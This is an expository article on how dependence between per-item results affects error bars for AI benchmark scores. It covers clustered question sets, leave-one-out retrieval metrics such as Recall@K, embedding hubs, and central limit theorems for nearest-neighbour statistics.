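# Confidence intervals for benchmark scores when per-query results are dependent

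## What does an error bar on a benchmark score assume?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to measure and compare AI systems. The items might be exam questions for a language model, or photographs for an image-search model to match with one another. A grader marks the system's result on each item, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the benchmark score is the average of the marks. If two teams each built such a benchmark, they would pick different items, and the same system would score somewhat differently on each. An error bar estimates how large such differences typically are.

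Leaderboards typically rank models without any estimate of uncertainty, as *MÖVE* (2026), a language-model benchmark for the German public sector, points out. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that the error bars that do appear mostly rely on the version of the central limit theorem taught in introductory statistics courses. That version assumes that the results on different items are independent, meaning that knowing a system failed on one item doesn't change the odds that it fails on another. This assumption is false for several common kinds of benchmark.

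### From a score to an interval

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the results on n items and x̄ their mean, the score. An error bar requires a quantity that x̄ estimates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of possible questions, and takes the mean result over that population, μ, as the quantity of interest. *L2-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,000 tasks in second-language education, makes the same assumption. The population is a modelling device, since nobody drew these tasks from a list of all possible tasks, but without it the choice of items contributes no randomness.

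The variance of a result is its average squared distance from its mean, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation. A result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). Call the variance of a single result s². If the n results are independent, the variance of their mean is s²/n, and the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score over repeated draws of the benchmark, is

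SE = s/√n, or √(p(1 − p)/n) for results of 0 and 1.

In practice the evaluator estimates s or p from the results at hand. This is the naive standard error.

The central limit theorem turns the standard error (SE) into a confidence interval. If the results are independent, share one distribution and have finite variance, the distribution of √n(x̄ − μ) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s² as n grows. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the interval x̄ ± 1.96 SE should contain μ for about 95% of the benchmarks one might have drawn. The actual share is the method's coverage, and the stated 95% is its nominal coverage.

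If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, the naive standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8%. Halving the interval's width would take 4,000 questions.

### What correlation does to the variance

The covariance of two results is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to succeed or fail together, and zero when they are independent. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Without any assumption of independence, the variance of the score is

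Var(x̄) = (1/n²) [ Σ Var(xᵢ) + Σ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) ],

where the first sum runs over the n items and the second over all ordered pairs of different items. For 1,000 questions the first sum has 1,000 terms and the second has 999,000, so covariances far too small to notice in any one pair can dominate the total. The naive formula sets all of them to zero.

Suppose instead that every result has variance s² and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The second sum is then n(n − 1)ρs², and

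Var(x̄) = (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The same expression holds for unequal correlations if ρ stands for their average over all pairs. How the standard error changes as the benchmark grows depends on how ρ changes. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for a system that is right 70% of the time.

| Items | Naive (ρ = 0) | ρ = 1/n | ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
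| 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 1.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.45 |

A correlation of 1/n doubles the variance at every size. The standard error still shrinks in the usual way, but the naive formula understates it by a constant factor of about 1.4, and nominal 95% intervals cover about 83% of the time if the score is close to normal. A correlation fixed at 0.001 is much worse. The standard error levels off at s√ρ, here 1.45 points, and no number of further items brings it lower. With 100,000 items the naive interval would cover only about 15% of the time. (Covariances can also be negative on balance, in which case the naive interval is too wide.)

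Grouped items are the textbook case. Let the n items come in clusters of m, say m questions about each reading passage, with correlation ρ inside a cluster and none between clusters. Each item now has m − 1 correlated partners, so the second sum has n(m − 1) terms of size ρs² and the rest vanish:

Var(x̄) = (s²/n)(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) credits it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in results that lies between clusters. The factor is 1 when ρ = 0, so clustering doesn't increase the variance, and it rises to m when ρ = 1, where the n items carry as much information as n/m independent ones. The average correlation over all pairs of items in the benchmark is (m − 1)ρ/(n − 1), which shrinks roughly as 1/n if m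 is fixed. Clusters of fixed size therefore belong in the 1/n column of the table, and adding more of them keeps reducing the error.

The factor can be large in practice. Qiu scored one small model on repeated draws of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a grade-school mathematics benchmark that turns each question template into many variants. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The naive interval had nearly the same width in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The design effect accounts for most of the increase in standard deviation. With an intraclass correlation of 0.74, which Qiu estimated on separate questions, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66. Multiplying the naive standard error of 3.4 points by its square root, 2.77, gives 9.4,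 close to the measured 9.2. Miller's clustered standard error instead estimates the covariances that the naive formula omits from the evaluated results.

### Retrieval scores

In question answering, the dependence comes from how someone collected the items. Retrieval adds a second route, through the scoring itself.

An embedding model assigns each item a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar items have vectors that are close together. For example, *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (Patel, Tolias and Matas, 2024) scales every image's vector to length one and measures the similarity of two images by the dot product of their vectors. Given a query, the system ranks the items it searches, called the gallery, by their similarity to the query. A gallery item is a correct match if it belongs to the same class as the query, such as the same bird species, product or person.

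Recall@K is the share of queries with at least one item of the same class among their K nearest gallery items. Each query gets 1 or 0, and the score is again a mean. The name causes some confusion because in classical information retrieval, and in the work of Patel and colleagues, recall at k is the fraction of all correct items that appear in the top k. A query with five correct items in the gallery, one of which is its nearest neighbour, scores 1 at K = 1 under the first definition and 0.2 under the second. *STIR* (2023) notes that papers on metric learning, the training of embedding models, often report the first as recall.

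The queries and the gallery may be separate collections. In one car-parts test in *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (Govindappa, 2026), the queries are 2,062 photographs from garages and workshops, and the gallery is 19,610 catalogue images. Leave-one-out retrieval uses a single collection, with each item in turn as the query and all the others as the gallery. Govindappa uses this protocol for the 60,502 test images of Stanford Online Products, a standard set of product photographs. *VisDrone-ReID* (Bilbis, Baisa and Jayavel, 2026) also uses it, searching for each of 30,160 images of people and vehicles, cut from drone video, among the other 30,159.

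Leave-one-out evaluation needs only one labelled collection instead of two, which is the advantage Zhdanov and Karpukhin (2023) give for it in *Catching Image Retrieval Generalization*. They also point out that the terms of the leave-one-out average depend on one another, so the conditions of the central limit theorem fail, and they conclude that no theoretical bounds on the score's error are available. The dependence does violate the conditions of the theorem as stated above, but the conclusion needs more argument, because a score can be approximately normal even when its terms are dependent.

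### Shape, variance and target

That disagreement is easier to handle if we separate three questions about an interval: whether the score's distribution over repeated test sets is close to normal, whether the standard error matches the score's actual spread across those test sets, and which quantity the interval is meant to contain.

The normal approximation can fail even when questions are independent. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such benchmarks with 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the naive standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, even though the model's true accuracy is still uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues don't object to using the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

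Qiu's experiment is a failure of the second kind, in which the main fault was the intervals' width. Once widened by the square root of the design effect, they covered 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated draws, so the normal shape was adequate. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) reports a similar failure when a model is repeatedly fitted to part of a dataset and tested on the rest. Each data point is used for both training and testing, so the measured errors are correlated. Data points are reused in much the same way in leave-one-out retrieval. In one simulation with 90 observations, naive intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

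The target is the question evaluators most often leave unstated. For a retrieval score there are three candidates.

One is the score on exactly these items. With a fixed embedding model, a second run gives the same number, so there is no sampling error and nothing for an interval to express. (A language model that varies its answers from run to run still leaves some noise.)

Another is the success rate of new queries against this gallery, which a shop with a settled catalogue would want to know. Once the gallery is fixed, independently drawn queries have independent results, and the naive formula is correct. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calls independent, identically distributed queries a standard modelling assumption in information retrieval, and computes its intervals by resampling only the queries.

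The last is the expected score over new test sets of the same size, with both the queries and the gallery redrawn. A claim that one model recognises birds better than another, for example, is usually about this expected score.

This choice changes the standard error even when queries and gallery are separate. Suppose 1,000 independent queries succeed 70% of the time on average, but the success rate varies from one gallery to another with a standard deviation of 1 point. For new queries against this gallery, the standard error is 1.45 points. For new test sets, it is √(1.45² + 1²), or about 1.76 points, because all 1,000 results share the gallery's effect on the success rate. In the earlier formula, this shared effect gives every pair of results a correlation of about 0.0005, although the same results are independent when the target is new queries against this gallery. Adding more queries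 against the same gallery can't reduce the standard error for new test sets below 1 point.

Other fields make similar distinctions. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a language model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The usual interval is valid for accuracy on the wider set but too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Bates and colleagues distinguish the error of one fitted model from the average error of models fitted to new datasets of the same size. They prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error better than it estimates the error of the one fitted model.

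The words "of the same size" are essential to the third target because Recall@1 depends on the test set's make-up. Zhdanov and Karpukhin show that it falls steadily on Stanford Online Products as the number of classes grows, since a larger gallery contains more wrong neighbours. A classifier's expected accuracy on independent items, by contrast, is the same however many items the test contains.

An evaluator also has to define "new" by choosing a sampling unit. On *VisDrone-ReID*, the two best models find a correct nearest neighbour for 92.2% and 91.8% of queries. The naive 95% interval around the higher figure is about ±0.3 points, calculated as if the 30,160 images were independent draws. But the images show 2,030 people and vehicles, about 15 images each, and come from only 17 drone videos. For a claim about new footage, the number of independent draws is closer to 17.

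## How does leave-one-out retrieval make one query's result depend on another's?

In a leave-one-out evaluation of n items, each item is the query once and part of the gallery n − 1 times. Its embedding affects its own result and can also affect the results of other queries, so results can depend on one another even when the items are drawn independently. Replacing a single item and tracking which results change shows these dependencies.

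### Replacing one item

Under Recall@K, a query's result depends on its own class and on the classes of its K nearest neighbours. Suppose an evaluator swaps item j for a new item. The swap can change

- the result of j's own query, because a different item now makes it;
- the results of queries that had j among their K nearest neighbours;
- the results of queries that have the new item among their K nearest neighbours.

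All other queries keep the same K neighbours, so their results don't change. *A new method of normal approximation* (Chatterjee, 2008) uses this observation in a proof about nearest-neighbour statistics.

The table shows the effect for K = 1, with six items on a line and two classes, red and blue. Item b moves from position 1 to position 7, while the other five stay where they are.

| Item | Class | Position | Nearest item before | Result before | Nearest item after | Result after |
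|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | red | 0 | b (red) | 1 | c (blue) | 0 |
| b | red | 1, then 7 | a (red) | 1 | d (blue) | 0 |
| c | blue | 4 | d (blue) | 1 | d (blue) | 1 |
| d | blue | 6 | c (blue) | 1 | b (red) | 0 |
| e | red | 10 | d (blue) | 0 | b (red) | 1 |
| f | blue | 15 | e (red) | 0 | e (red) | 0 |

Moving one item flips four results and lowers Recall@1 from 4/6 to 2/6. Item b fails because its nearest neighbour is now blue. Item a fails because it loses the red neighbour that made it succeed. Item b becomes the nearest neighbour of both d and e, so d fails and e succeeds.

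At K = 1, two queries that are each other's nearest neighbour, as c and d are before the move, must get the same result. Both succeed if their classes match, and both fail if they don't. If a test set consisted entirely of such pairs, with no other dependence, the results would form clusters of two with an intraclass correlation of 1. The design effect would be 2, and the naive standard error would be too small by a factor of 1.4.

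Swapping one item can change only a bounded number of other results, however large the test set, because an item can be the nearest neighbour of only a limited number of others. This is called local dependence. On a line, the limit is two, one on each side, and a similar limit holds in any number of dimensions. If two items lie in a cone with its tip at item x and an opening angle below 60°, the farther one is closer to its companion than to x, so at most one item in the cone can have x as its nearest neighbour. *A simple measure of conditional dependence* (2019) points out that a fixed number of such cones covers the whole space, however many items there are. With K neighbours instead of one, each cone can contain at most K items that have x among their nearest. Chatterjee's version of the bound is 2αK affected results, not counting the swapped item's own, where α is the number of 60° cones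 needed to cover the space.

The bound is too large to be useful in practice for real embeddings. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) derives a bound for K = 1 from the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. The kissing number is 2 on a line, 6 in the plane and 196,560 in 24 dimensions. The number for 24 dimensions is more than three times the number of test images in Stanford Online Products, and embeddings often have a thousand dimensions or more.

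Each of the n queries has K neighbours, so an item serves as a neighbour exactly K times on average, whatever the dimension. Replacing a randomly chosen item with another random draw therefore affects at most 1 + 2K results on average, or three for Recall@1. Items that serve as neighbours far more often than average remain a concern.

### Hubs

An item's neighbour count is the number of other items that have it among their K nearest neighbours. In the example, d has a count of 2 and f has a count of 0 before the move. An item with a very high count is called a hub. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (*Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, 2021) credit the formal description of hubs to Radovanović and colleagues, who observed that a few points collect very high counts when the data have many independent directions of variation.

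*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains the effect with points drawn from a normal distribution in many dimensions. Two independent points lie almost at right angles as seen from the centre of the distribution. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore slightly closer to every other point, so it becomes a hub, appearing in many neighbour lists. Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points become hubs instead.

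Researchers disagree about whether high dimensionality alone produces hubs. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, drew sets of 500 points from seven kinds of distribution and found that neighbour counts became more unequal as the dimension rose. He concludes that hubs are a generic consequence of high-dimensional geometry. But when Salvy and colleagues spread points evenly over a sphere, where no point is more central than another, hubs disappeared even in high dimensions. They favour a density explanation, in which an item's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where the data are denser, so points in dense regions are counted as neighbours more often. On this account, hubs come from the data distribution, and a larger test set won't remove them.

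According to *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025), the usual measure of the problem is the skewness of the neighbour counts, or how far their distribution stretches towards high values. Salvy and colleagues report two quantities that are easier to interpret: the average count of the top 1% of items as a multiple of the overall average, and the share of items that are never a neighbour of any other item. The table gives their figures for K = 5, with ranges across four image collections for the first four models and results on music for CLAP, an audio model.

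| Embedding model | Dimensions | Top 1%, multiple of average count | Never a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 9.8–16.6 | 20–31% |
| InceptionV3 | 2,048 | 5.7–12.9 | 20–28% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4–6.5 | 10–14% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0–10.1 | 20–26% |
| CLAP | 1,024 | 4.9 | 9% |

Without hubs, the multiple would be slightly above 2, and fewer than 1% of items would never be neighbours. At K = 5 the average count is 5, so a multiple of 16.6 means the top items each appear in about 83 neighbour lists. In a test set of 10,000 items, removing one of these items could change up to 84 results, including its own, and move Recall@5 by as much as 0.84 percentage points.

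Many retrieval models scale their vectors to length one, which places every item on a sphere. When Salvy and colleagues did this to the embeddings in the table, the average multiple fell from 8.8 to 6.0 and the average share of items that are never neighbours fell from 20% to 12%. The hubs persist because the items aren't spread evenly over the sphere.

Whether a hub helps or harms the score depends on its class. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeighborRetr*, use an existing distinction between good hubs, which are often neighbours of items of their own class, and bad hubs, which are often neighbours of items of other classes. For K = 1 this gives another way to write the score. Let G(x) be the number of queries of x's own class that have x as their nearest neighbour. Counting successes by neighbour instead of by query,

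Recall@1 = (1/n) Σ G(x).

A few items with large values of G can therefore account for much of the score. Lin and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they used captions to search for images with CLIP, a model that embeds text and images in the same space. Relevant images tended to have lower counts, and many of the hubs were bad, although the split is approximate because they inferred relevance from the similarity of captions. A bad hub can make many queries fail together. In a new test set without it, some of those queries might succeed, but others would still fail because their next neighbour is also wrong. The neighbour count is therefore an upper limit on how many other queries an item's removal can affect, and the correlation between results can be much weaker than the count suggests.

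### A separate gallery

*A unifying mutual information view of metric learning* (2020) describes evaluation on four standard test sets. Three of them, CUB-200-2011 (birds), Cars-196 (car models) and Stanford Online Products, use leave-one-out retrieval. The fourth, In-Shop (clothing), has separate query and gallery sets. INSTRE, a collection of photographs of objects such as toys and books, also has separate sets, with 1,250 queries and 27,293 gallery images (*Region-Aware CLS Token Augmentation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*, 2026).

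When the gallery is separate from the queries, replacing a query changes only that query's result. Replacing a gallery item can change many results, but the gallery is fixed when the target is the success rate of new queries against it. The naive interval is therefore valid for that target, provided the queries are drawn independently. Several photographs of the same toy would not be independent draws.

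This argument doesn't apply to leave-one-out retrieval, because fixing the gallery also fixes all the queries and leaves nothing random. An evaluator could instead use half the items as queries and the other half as the gallery. If the items are drawn independently, the query results are then independent given the gallery. But the split halves the number of queries and changes the task, since each query has about half as many correct matches and half as many wrong candidates.

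Hubs also occur in separate galleries. Bogolin and colleagues counted how often text queries retrieved each video in a gallery, for four models on one benchmark and one model on four others. In every case, a small number of videos were retrieved disproportionately often. When new queries are run against the same gallery, hubs may lower the success rate, but they don't make the results dependent. They matter for the expected score over new test sets, because a hub in a newly drawn gallery shifts many results at once. This is one reason the success rate can vary between galleries, as in the earlier example, where it had a standard deviation of 1 point.

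Hub statistics from the two designs aren't directly comparable. *HypRAG* (2026) reports that, with one text-embedding method, 97.45% of a gallery of 100,000 passages didn't appear in the top ten results for any of 6,980 queries. Those queries have only 69,800 places to fill, so at least 30% of the passages would go unretrieved even without hubs. The evidence of hubs is that only about 2,550 passages filled all the places, an average of 27 each.

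### The link to nearest-neighbour classification

Leave-one-out Recall@1 is also a standard quantity in statistics under another name. The one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item the class of the closest labelled item. To estimate its error by leave-one-out cross-validation, one removes each item in turn, predicts its class from the remaining n − 1, and counts the wrong predictions. No fitting takes place beyond storing the labelled items. Write yᵢ for the class of item i and ν(i) for its nearest other item. The prediction for i is the class of ν(i), which is correct exactly when query i succeeds at K = 1. Therefore

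Recall@1 = (1/n) Σ 1[y_ν(i) = yᵢ] = 1 − (1/n) Σ 1[y_ν(i) ≠ yᵢ] = 1 − leave-one-out error,

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) likewise describes Recall@1 as the accuracy of inferring an item's class from its nearest neighbour. In *iStructTab* (2026), a leave-one-out classifier of this kind labels 79.1% of lesions correctly from embeddings that combine images with tabular data. That figure is also the model's leave-one-out Recall@1.

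Results about the classifier's leave-one-out error therefore apply directly to Recall@1. Celisse and Mary-Huard (2015), in *Theoretical analysis of cross-validation*, collect several of them, some from the 1970s. If the items are independent draws from one population, then by symmetry every term in the Recall@1 average has the same expected value, which is the probability that a new query finds a correct nearest neighbour among n − 1 other draws. The average has that expected value too, whether or not the terms are independent. Leave-one-out Recall@1 is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected score over new test sets of the same size, although dependence between the terms changes its spread around that value.

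The identity holds only for K = 1. With more neighbours, the classifier usually takes a majority vote, while Recall@K requires just one correct item. If a red query's three nearest neighbours are red, blue and blue, the query succeeds under Recall@3, but the classifier labels it blue. The replacement argument applies to both measures because both depend only on the K nearest items.

### Local metrics and whole-ranking metrics

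Other retrieval metrics use more of the ranking. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) recommends MAP@R, on the grounds that Recall@1 can give a perfect score to rankings of very different quality. R is the number of other items in the query's class. Each of the R nearest items scores 0 if it is incorrect, and otherwise scores the share of correct items up to and including its place. MAP@R is the average of these R scores. It is still local if classes are small, with R in the role of K. But it also links results through class size, because replacing an item with one of another class changes R for every remaining member of both classes. Their results can then change even if neither item was near them.

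Mean average precision without a cutoff uses the whole ranking. For each query, it calculates the share of items that are correct from the top of the ranking down to each correct match, then averages those shares. Suppose a query has two correct matches, at ranks 1 and 10. Its average precision is (1/1 + 2/10)/2 = 0.600. If a new wrong item enters at rank 5, the second match drops to rank 11 and the average precision becomes (1/1 + 2/11)/2 = 0.591, while Recall@1 doesn't change. Any new item that ranks above a query's last correct match changes that query's result, so a single swap can alter nearly every result in the test set. Most of the changes may be small, but counting the affected results no longer gives a useful limit.

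A cutoff limits the effect of swapping one image to a small share of the results only if the cutoff is small compared with the test set. One variant in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020) stops at the 1,000 nearest items. A swap can then affect up to 2,001 results on average, which is about 3% of the Stanford Online Products test set but about a third of the 5,924 test images in CUB-200-2011.

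### Classes as sampling units

All of these links would arise even if the items were drawn independently, but retrieval benchmarks rarely draw them that way. If 1,000 photographs were drawn independently from a catalogue of a million equally common products, the expected number of pairs showing the same product would be about 0.5, so almost every query would fail for lack of a correct match. Benchmark builders avoid this by choosing classes and collecting several images of each. They also assign whole classes to training or testing, so the test classes are new to the model. When the claim is about new classes, the natural sampling unit is the class.

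*Learning to Align Generative Appearance Priors for Fine-grained Image Retrieval* (2026) gives the sizes of the usual test splits. The last two columns of the table show standard errors, in percentage points, for a score of 70%. The final column uses the design effect, assuming equal class sizes and, for illustration, an intraclass correlation of 0.1.

| Test set | Images | Classes | Images per class | Naive | With correlation 0.1 |
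|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 5,924 | 100 | 59 | 0.60 | 1.56 |
| Cars-196 | 8,131 | 98 | 83 | 0.51 | 1.54 |
| Stanford Online Products | 60,502 | 11,316 | 5.3 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The same modest correlation multiplies the standard error by about 2.6 for birds and 3 for cars, but by only 1.2 for products, because each product has few images. Some correlation is likely, since a bird species with unmistakable plumage is easy to match in most of its photographs, and one that resembles other species is hard to match in most of them.

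The design effect assumes that clusters are independent of one another, as in the earlier example of questions about reading passages. Retrieval classes aren't independent, because they share a gallery. If the test set contains two similar species of gull, photographs of each can worsen the other's results, and if a new draw of species includes only one of them, its results may improve. Replacing one species in CUB-200-2011 replaces about 59 images. This changes the queries made with those images, and it can also change the result of any other query that had one of the old images, or now has one of the new ones, among its K nearest neighbours.

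## Does dependence rule out the central limit theorem?

Zhdanov and Karpukhin conclude that, because per-query results in leave-one-out Recall@1 are dependent, the central limit theorem doesn't apply and it's impossible to establish theoretical bounds on the score's error. Their remedy, Grouped Recall@K, scores separate groups of classes and treats the group scores as independent.

Dependence doesn't by itself rule out a normal limit, because independence is sufficient for one but not necessary. In the earlier example of a test set made up entirely of mutual nearest neighbours, the two results in each pair are always equal, but the pairs are independent. The score is the average of the n/2 pair results, so the standard central limit theorem applies and the score is approximately normal.

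In a real test set, neighbour relations overlap. Item a may be the nearest neighbour of b, and b of c, so the results don't split into independent groups. A proof has to rely on the weaker fact that each item affects only a few results. (Bounds don't always need a normal limit either. Celisse and Mary-Huard quote one for leave-one-out error that holds for any finite number of items.)

### Central limit theorems for nearest neighbours

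*Sums of functions of nearest neighbor distances, moment bounds, limit theorems* (Breiman and Bickel, 1983) proves that sums in which each term depends on a random point and the distance to its nearest neighbour are approximately normal when the points come from a bounded, continuous probability density. Chatterjee describes the proof as a difficult extension of an older method for sequences. That method cuts a sequence into long blocks separated by short gaps, so that the blocks are nearly independent and the gaps contribute too little to matter.

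The theorem doesn't cover Recall@K, because a retrieval result depends on the neighbours' classes and not on their distances. It also assumes that the data distribution has a density, which rules out points on a lower-dimensional surface, such as the sphere that contains all embeddings of length one.

Another approach uses dependency graphs, which Chatterjee (2014), in *A short survey of Stein's method*, traces to Louis Chen's 1971 doctoral thesis. In such a graph, groups of results with no link between them are independent, and the sum of the results is close to normal if each has few links. Nearest-neighbour results don't fit directly, because any two items might turn out to be neighbours, so a graph drawn before seeing the data has to link every pair.

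In *Normal Approximation in Geometric Probability*, Penrose and Yukich avoid this problem for results that stabilise, meaning that changes beyond some random distance from a point don't affect its result. Their theorem allows labelled points, and one of their examples is almost exactly the case in dispute. Each point is red or green, with probabilities that depend on its location. A point's result is 0 if its nearest neighbour has the same colour and 1 otherwise. The average result is one minus leave-one-out Recall@1 with two classes, and Penrose and Yukich derive a central limit theorem for the sum of the results.

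The example comes from a test of whether two samples have the same distribution. The test counts how often neighbouring data points belong to different samples. Kanekar (2025), in *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph*, notes that statisticians use a normal approximation for this test when the samples are too large to shuffle the labels repeatedly.

Penrose and Yukich make two assumptions that an evaluator might question. They assume that the points have a bounded density and that the number of points is random and follows a Poisson distribution, which makes separate regions of space independent. *Normal approximation for stabilizing functionals* (2017) gives similar results for a fixed number of labelled points. Chatterjee's 2008 theorem also uses a fixed number of points and doesn't require a density, so it fits retrieval better.

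### Chatterjee's replacement method

Chatterjee builds on an observation that Charles Stein published in 1972. A variable Z is standard normal if and only if E[Zφ(Z)] = E[φ′(Z)] for every φ in a large class of smooth functions, where E is the expected value and φ′ is the derivative of φ. A variable that nearly satisfies the equation is therefore nearly normal, but near-equality is hard to check for a complicated score.

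Let W be √n times the score, minus its expected value, and let σ² be the variance of W. Chatterjee takes an independent copy of the whole test set and measures what happens when items are replaced by their copies. Let Δⱼ be the change in W from replacing item j alone. Let Δⱼᴬ be the change from replacing j in a test set where some other group of items, A, has already been replaced. Multiply Δⱼ by Δⱼᴬ, average over groups A with suitable weights, add up over j and halve the total. The result, T, has expected value σ², and

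δ_W ≤ √Var(E[T | W]) / σ² + (1/2σ³) Σ E|Δⱼ|³.

Here δ_W is the Wasserstein distance between the standardised score, W/σ, and a standard normal variable. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The first term is small if T hardly varies, and the second is small if no single replacement changes the score much.

For independent results x₁, …, xₙ with copies x′₁, …, x′ₙ, T is (1/2n) Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)². This average approaches a constant as n grows, which gives the ordinary central limit theorem. When results are dependent, T still approaches a constant if the effects of replacing different items are mostly unrelated.

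An interaction graph makes this condition precise. Two items i and j don't interact if replacing j has the same effect on the score whether or not i has been replaced. For example, suppose K = 1 and a red query's two nearest items are red and its third is blue. Moving one red item far away doesn't change the result if the other is still in place, but makes the query fail if the other has also been moved. The two red items therefore interact, even though only one of them is the query's nearest neighbour.

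For this reason, Chatterjee links two items if both are among the K + 1 nearest neighbours of some item, not just the K nearest. He also links each item to its own K + 1 nearest neighbours. Unlike a dependency graph, this graph depends on the data, so it doesn't have to link every pair that might have been close.

Suppose that replacing one item changes at most B results, and that no item has more than D − 1 links, even after four more items join the test set. For results between 0 and 1, Chatterjee's general theorem then gives

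δ_W ≤ (1/√n) (C B²D/σ² + B³/(2σ³)),

where C is a fixed number whose value he doesn't calculate. If B, D and σ² stay fixed, the distance to normality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for independent results.

### The bound for nearest-neighbour scores

Chatterjee's Theorem 3.4 applies the method to averages of nearest-neighbour results. There are n ≥ 4 items, drawn independently from one distribution in d dimensions. The distance between two items has a continuous distribution, so ties don't occur. The result of query ℓ, written f_ℓ, may be any function of item ℓ and its K nearest neighbours. For any p ≥ 8 for which γₚ is finite,

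δ_W ≤ Cα³K⁴γₚ^(2/p) / (σ² n^((p−8)/2p)) + Cα³K³γₚ^(3/p) / (σ³ n^((p−6)/2p)).

The remaining symbols are

- γₚ, the largest value of E|f_ℓ|ᵖ over the n queries, which is large if results occasionally take extreme values;
- α, the number of 60° cones needed to cover d-dimensional space, which limits how many queries can share a neighbour;
- C, again a fixed number that Chatterjee doesn't calculate.

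Benchmark results between 0 and 1 have γₚ ≤ 1 for every p, so p can be as large as we like. Both powers of n then approach √n, and the bound simplifies to

δ_W ≤ (Cα³/√n) (K⁴/σ² + K³/σ³).

With everything else fixed, quadrupling the number of items halves the bound. But increasing the number of neighbours, K, from 1 to 10 multiplies the first term by 10,000, and it would take 100 million times as many items to compensate.

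This dependence on K is probably too pessimistic. Chatterjee's bound shrinks only if K grows more slowly than n^(1/8), which is 10 when n is 100 million. Kanekar proves a normal limit for counts of neighbours from the other sample when K grows more slowly than n^(1/4), which is 100 for the same n. The proof assumes a Poisson number of items, and Kanekar expects that a different argument would allow any K for which K/n tends to 0. A large K is also a problem for Recall@K because it pushes the score towards 1 and σ² towards 0.

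The variance σ² is n times the variance of the score. In the notation of the earlier formula for correlated results, σ² = s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the naive variance multiplied by the effect of dependence. Chatterjee's theorem takes σ² as given, so it can show that a score is close to normal but doesn't give the width of the confidence interval.

### Adding class labels

Theorem 3.4 does not apply directly to Recall@K, because it is stated for results that depend only on the positions of the points, and a retrieval result also depends on their classes.

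The natural change is to treat each item as a pair, its embedding and its class, and to draw the pairs independently. The proof still works. Chatterjee's general theorem allows items of any kind. The interaction graph uses only distances between embeddings, so labels don't alter it. The proof's central step is that a query keeps its result if the query and its K nearest neighbours all stay the same. That remains true with labels, since an item that hasn't been replaced keeps its class. The cone argument that limits the number of affected queries also uses only the geometry of the embeddings.

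Unit-length embeddings cause no difficulty, because the theorem doesn't need a density. Ranking unit vectors by dot product is the same as ranking them by distance, since the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their dot product. But if the same image can occur twice in a test set, ties have positive probability and the condition on distances fails. An evaluator would then have to remove duplicates or extend the proof to cover a rule for breaking ties.

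Leave-one-out Recall@K is therefore approximately normal for large enough n, provided K and the dimension are fixed and σ² is bounded away from zero. This contradicts the 2023 argument that dependence rules out the central limit theorem.

### From distance to coverage

A small Wasserstein distance only loosely limits the error in coverage. The Kolmogorov distance is more relevant because coverage depends on the probability that the score falls beyond a limit. It is the largest difference between P(W/σ ≤ t) and P(Z ≤ t) over all t. If this distance is 0.01 and the standard error is correct, a nominal 95% interval has coverage between 93% and 97%, because each end of the interval can contribute an error of up to one percentage point.

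Lachièze-Rey and Peccati (2015), in *New Kolmogorov bounds for functionals of binomial point processes*, recall the standard result that the Kolmogorov distance is at most twice the square root of the Wasserstein distance. A Wasserstein distance of 0.01 therefore gives a Kolmogorov distance of up to 0.2, which would allow a 95% interval to have coverage as low as 55%. The conversion also weakens a bound of order 1/√n to one of order 1/n^(1/4).

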